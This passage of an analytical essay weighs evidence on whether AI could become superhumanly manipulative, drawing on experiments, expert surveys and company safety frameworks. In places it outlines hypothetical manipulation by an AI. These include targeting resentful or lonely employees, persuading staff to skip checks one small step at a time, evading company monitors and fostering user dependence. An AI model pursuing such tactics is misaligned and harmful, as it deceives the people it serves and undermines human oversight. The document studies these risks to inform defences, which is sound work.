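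Researchers can test how well existing systems model people. In an interview quoted in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation than you*, Hinton says that AI has learned manipulative skills "just from trying to predict the next word" in documents written by people, who often manipulate one another. This is the compression argument again, and the emotion vectors in Claude support part of it. Hinton also says that if an AI and a person can both see someone's Facebook page, the AI is better at manipulating them. He may have had in mind the debating experiment by Salvi and colleagues, but it supplied a few demographic facts, not Facebook pages. In the much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personal information added little to persuasion.

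*… But People Will Never Forget How You Made Them Feel* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would surely have noticed patterns in human emotional responses, even if it felt nothing itself. This is likely, but how useful those patterns were would depend on how strong they were, and the limits on prediction described earlier would still apply.

The premise about trying many approaches has the most support, because large platforms already do this every day. It applies less well to Bostrom's example of the guard. A platform can test a message on a million users, but a system that needs one particular guard to open a door can't practise on him without raising suspicion. It would have to practise on similar people or on simulations. In the game with two squares described earlier, an adversary trained on a simulated player worked nearly as well on real ones, but that game is very different from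 deciding whether to release a dangerous machine.

Yudkowsky tried the guard example on people in 2002. He played an isolated AI in text conversations with two volunteers who were sure that nothing could persuade them to release it, and both of them did. He later played three more games for larger sums, winning one and losing two. The results suggest that people's confidence that they can resist persuasion is a poor guide to whether they will. But the players knew it was a game, there were only five of them, and Yudkowsky has kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can tell what persuaded them.

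### Whether people resist when it matters

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think most real-world tasks leave little room to outperform humans, especially humans who work in teams and use tools. Chess is an exception, but they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

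Self-interest is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's case. They criticise an earlier Google DeepMind study of dangerous capabilities, in which some tests asked people whether they believed a claim after talking to a model, and people lost nothing by agreeing. Other tests asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many would do without any manipulation. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that little can be learned from such tests about whether a model could get someone to do something dangerous.

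DeepMind's later experiment partly supports them, because the model changed people's beliefs more than their actions. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the model's success in one subject did not predict its success in another. If manipulation is a set of separate skills, each tied to a subject, a system might not become superhuman at all of them at once. But one model's uneven results can't rule out that possibility, because a far more capable model might do well in every subject.

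There is also evidence that people fail to protect their interests when they don't notice anything wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), includes an experiment in which an AI system tried to cause errors in the work of 108 people, who had up to 30 minutes and $30 at stake. Their error rate rose by 40 percentage points. The participants presumably wanted the money, but wanting to be right does little to protect people from a helper that quietly supplies wrong information.

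Fraud raises a similar doubt about high stakes, because criminals do talk people out of their life savings. Narayanan and Kapoor predict only that AI will be no better at this than trained humans, so fraud doesn't refute them. But a system that was only as good as a skilled fraudster could still do great harm if it could hold a million conversations at once. They also admit that their prediction needs refining, because it's unclear how to count ordinary human limits such as running out of patience. A machine that succeeds because it never gets tired may not be cleverer than a human persuader, but it can do just as much harm to the person it persuades.

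Another defence is to ask a different company's assistant for a second opinion, for example when one assistant urges someone to move their savings today. This helps only if the person thinks to ask and the two systems don't share the same fault. Two chatbots trained on similar data and rewarded for similar kinds of approval might both encourage the same bad idea.

Trust can also fall sharply once people know the tactics. The labels that Smith and colleagues added to a chatbot's messages greatly reduced its influence. Bengio and colleagues report that a more general warning, labelling content as AI-generated, has not proved effective against manipulation. They also cite a study which found that people who know a lot about AI are just as easy to deceive as others. These results are compatible, because a reader can know that a machine wrote a message without knowing what the message is meant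 to do. A superintelligence might also use tactics that nobody has a name for, and then no one could write labels that identify them.

### Needing only a few people, and having more time

Small average effects are less reassuring if a system needs to persuade only a few people. Suppose any one of 50 employees could unlock something useful to the system. Each employee it approaches has a 2% chance of agreeing, a 10% chance of reporting the attempt, and an 88% chance of doing neither. If one report ends the campaign, the chance of success is about 2 ÷ (2 + 10), or 17%.

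Now suppose the system can pick employees who are resentful or lonely and choose its words better, so that 6% agree and 3% report it. The chance of success rises to about two thirds. Most employees still do nothing, and an experiment that measured only the average effect would find only that the share of people persuaded rose from 2% to 6%. Making reports easier, or requiring two employees to agree, may protect against such a system more than teaching everyone to argue better.

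A trusted assistant also has months to influence someone, unlike the chatbots in most experiments. Bengio and colleagues note that in ordinary influence campaigns, getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. An assistant that people open every morning already reaches them. It can also start with small requests. An employee who would never hand over control of a computer system might let the assistant skip one tedious check, then another, and each request would look as harmless as those in the laboratory.

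Time also helps defenders detect manipulation. Over several months, a user may catch the assistant in a lie, and a company that examines conversations from millions of users may notice a pattern that no single user could see. This advantage disappears if the company is behind the manipulation or the system is good at avoiding its monitors. Experiments lasting a few minutes can't show which side gains more from a long relationship.

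Hinton has compared the future relationship between AI and people to that between an adult and a three-year-old who can be bribed with sweets. *… But People Will Never Forget How You Made Them Feel* makes a similar comparison, in which a woman is grateful that her partner, who dislikes cooking, has made her a meal, while her three-year-old daughter sees the same things and feels no gratitude. A superintelligence might be as far beyond adults as the mother is beyond the child. The comparison makes it easier to imagine tactics that people would fail to notice. But it assumes the gap in understanding that the argument needs to establish, and it leaves out defences that adults have and small children don't, such as written records, audits and the police.

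As a remedy, Hinton suggests building systems that care about people as a mother cares about her child. One objection in the same preprint is that a system rewarded for caring might learn to make people dependent, because dependent people need more care. A superintelligence might do this without anyone noticing.

### How institutions rate the risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the broadest institutional assessment. More than 100 experts guided its development, some of them nominated by governments and international bodies. The report draws on both sides of the dispute, since Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers and Kapoor was one of the writers. It doesn't necessarily represent any one contributor's views.

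Its summary of the experiments gives some idea of how far present systems are from superhuman persuasion. Three of the studies compared AI with people:

| Subject | Participants | Form | Change produced by AI | Change produced by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political propaganda | 8,221 | Text to read | 21.2 points | 23 points |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | Text to read | 9 points | 8 points |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | Conversation | 17 points | 9 points |

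AI did about as well as people when it wrote text for others to read. Its lead was much larger in conversations about trivia, where quick access to facts presumably helps a great deal. But the questions were simple, and people have little reason to cling to a wrong answer about trivia.

Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that persuasiveness rises by about 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o had an effect of roughly 9 points. At the estimated rate, adding another 9 points would take 100,000 times as much computing power, which makes a sudden leap from computing power alone less likely. But training specifically for persuasion increased the effect by up to half in the same experiments, and future systems may improve in ways that earlier models' computing power doesn't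 predict.

The experts find little systematic evidence outside the laboratory that manipulation by AI is widespread or works better than manipulation by people. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. That figure doesn't cover private conversations with AI assistants and companions, where prolonged manipulation would be most likely. The experts conclude that the risk could rise sharply through training and users' dependence on AI, or level off because of real-world complications. They also identify large gaps in the evidence, including how AI manipulation works and whether it produces false beliefs as effectively as true ones.

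Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, as Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places a model at the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and could reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. Google calls this level exploratory and recommends less demanding security for it than for AI that can automate AI research, partly because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself. The level concerns people who misuse a model, so a model could pursue goals of its own without reaching it. The framework covers that danger separately, by testing whether a model understands its situation and can evade oversight.

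Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) rates Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level for harmful manipulation, based on a test with 610 participants. The model used manipulative cues more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) gives that model the same rating. Its strongest result for changing beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with people who didn't talk to an AI. If 35% of the comparison group had changed their minds, about 66% of the people who talked to the model would have done so. The card doesn't give the threshold that would trigger closer examination, so outsiders can't tell from it how near the model came. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses harmful manipulation.

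OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. The first version, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk, and its highest level described a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o as a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. The revised framework tracks only capabilities that could cause severe harm that is new, measurable, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

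This reasoning applies to mass propaganda, which usually works slowly and leaves people time to respond. It applies less well if a model only needs to persuade one official in one afternoon. In October 2025, after the trouble with sycophancy, OpenAI said its ordinary safety tests for new models would now check whether they encourage emotional reliance. These tests cover how a model behaves but don't measure how much it could influence people if someone wanted it to.

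Other organisations still treat manipulation as a serious risk. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among seven critical areas, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that companies signing its safety chapter agree to assess. OpenAI is one of those companies, so it is still committed to assessing manipulation even though it changed its own framework. The code covers attempts to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

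Models from different companies also differ in which persuasion requests they comply with. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. A model that tries to persuade may not succeed, but a company that relies on refusals to limit misuse has to make them reliable before a model becomes highly persuasive.

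### Surveys and forecasts

Katja Grace and colleagues asked a related question in 2023, in the largest survey of AI researchers. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those invited, had all published at leading AI conferences. They were asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years, and 79% of those who answered chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI manipulating large-scale trends in public opinion. This shows that the worry is common among specialists, but not that they expect superhuman persuasion. Many mediocre chatbots could also sway public opinion, and people can think a scenario deserves concern without thinking it likely. Specialists in machine learning are also not necessarily good judges of how people respond to persuasion.

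Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, forecast more specifically in October 2023 that AI would become capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. This seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but both forecasts could come true if they concern different kinds of persuasion. A model might become better than any human at changing opinions that people lose nothing by changing, yet remain no better than a good salesperson at getting people to act against their interests.

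A fair test of the disagreement would give trained human persuaders and a model the same people, the same information and several weeks, and compare how often each got someone to give up money they wanted to keep. Such a test is hard to run partly for ethical reasons, because a realistic version has to risk real harm. King says Google DeepMind is exploring how to study higher-stakes manipulation ethically, including in conversations about deeply held personal beliefs.
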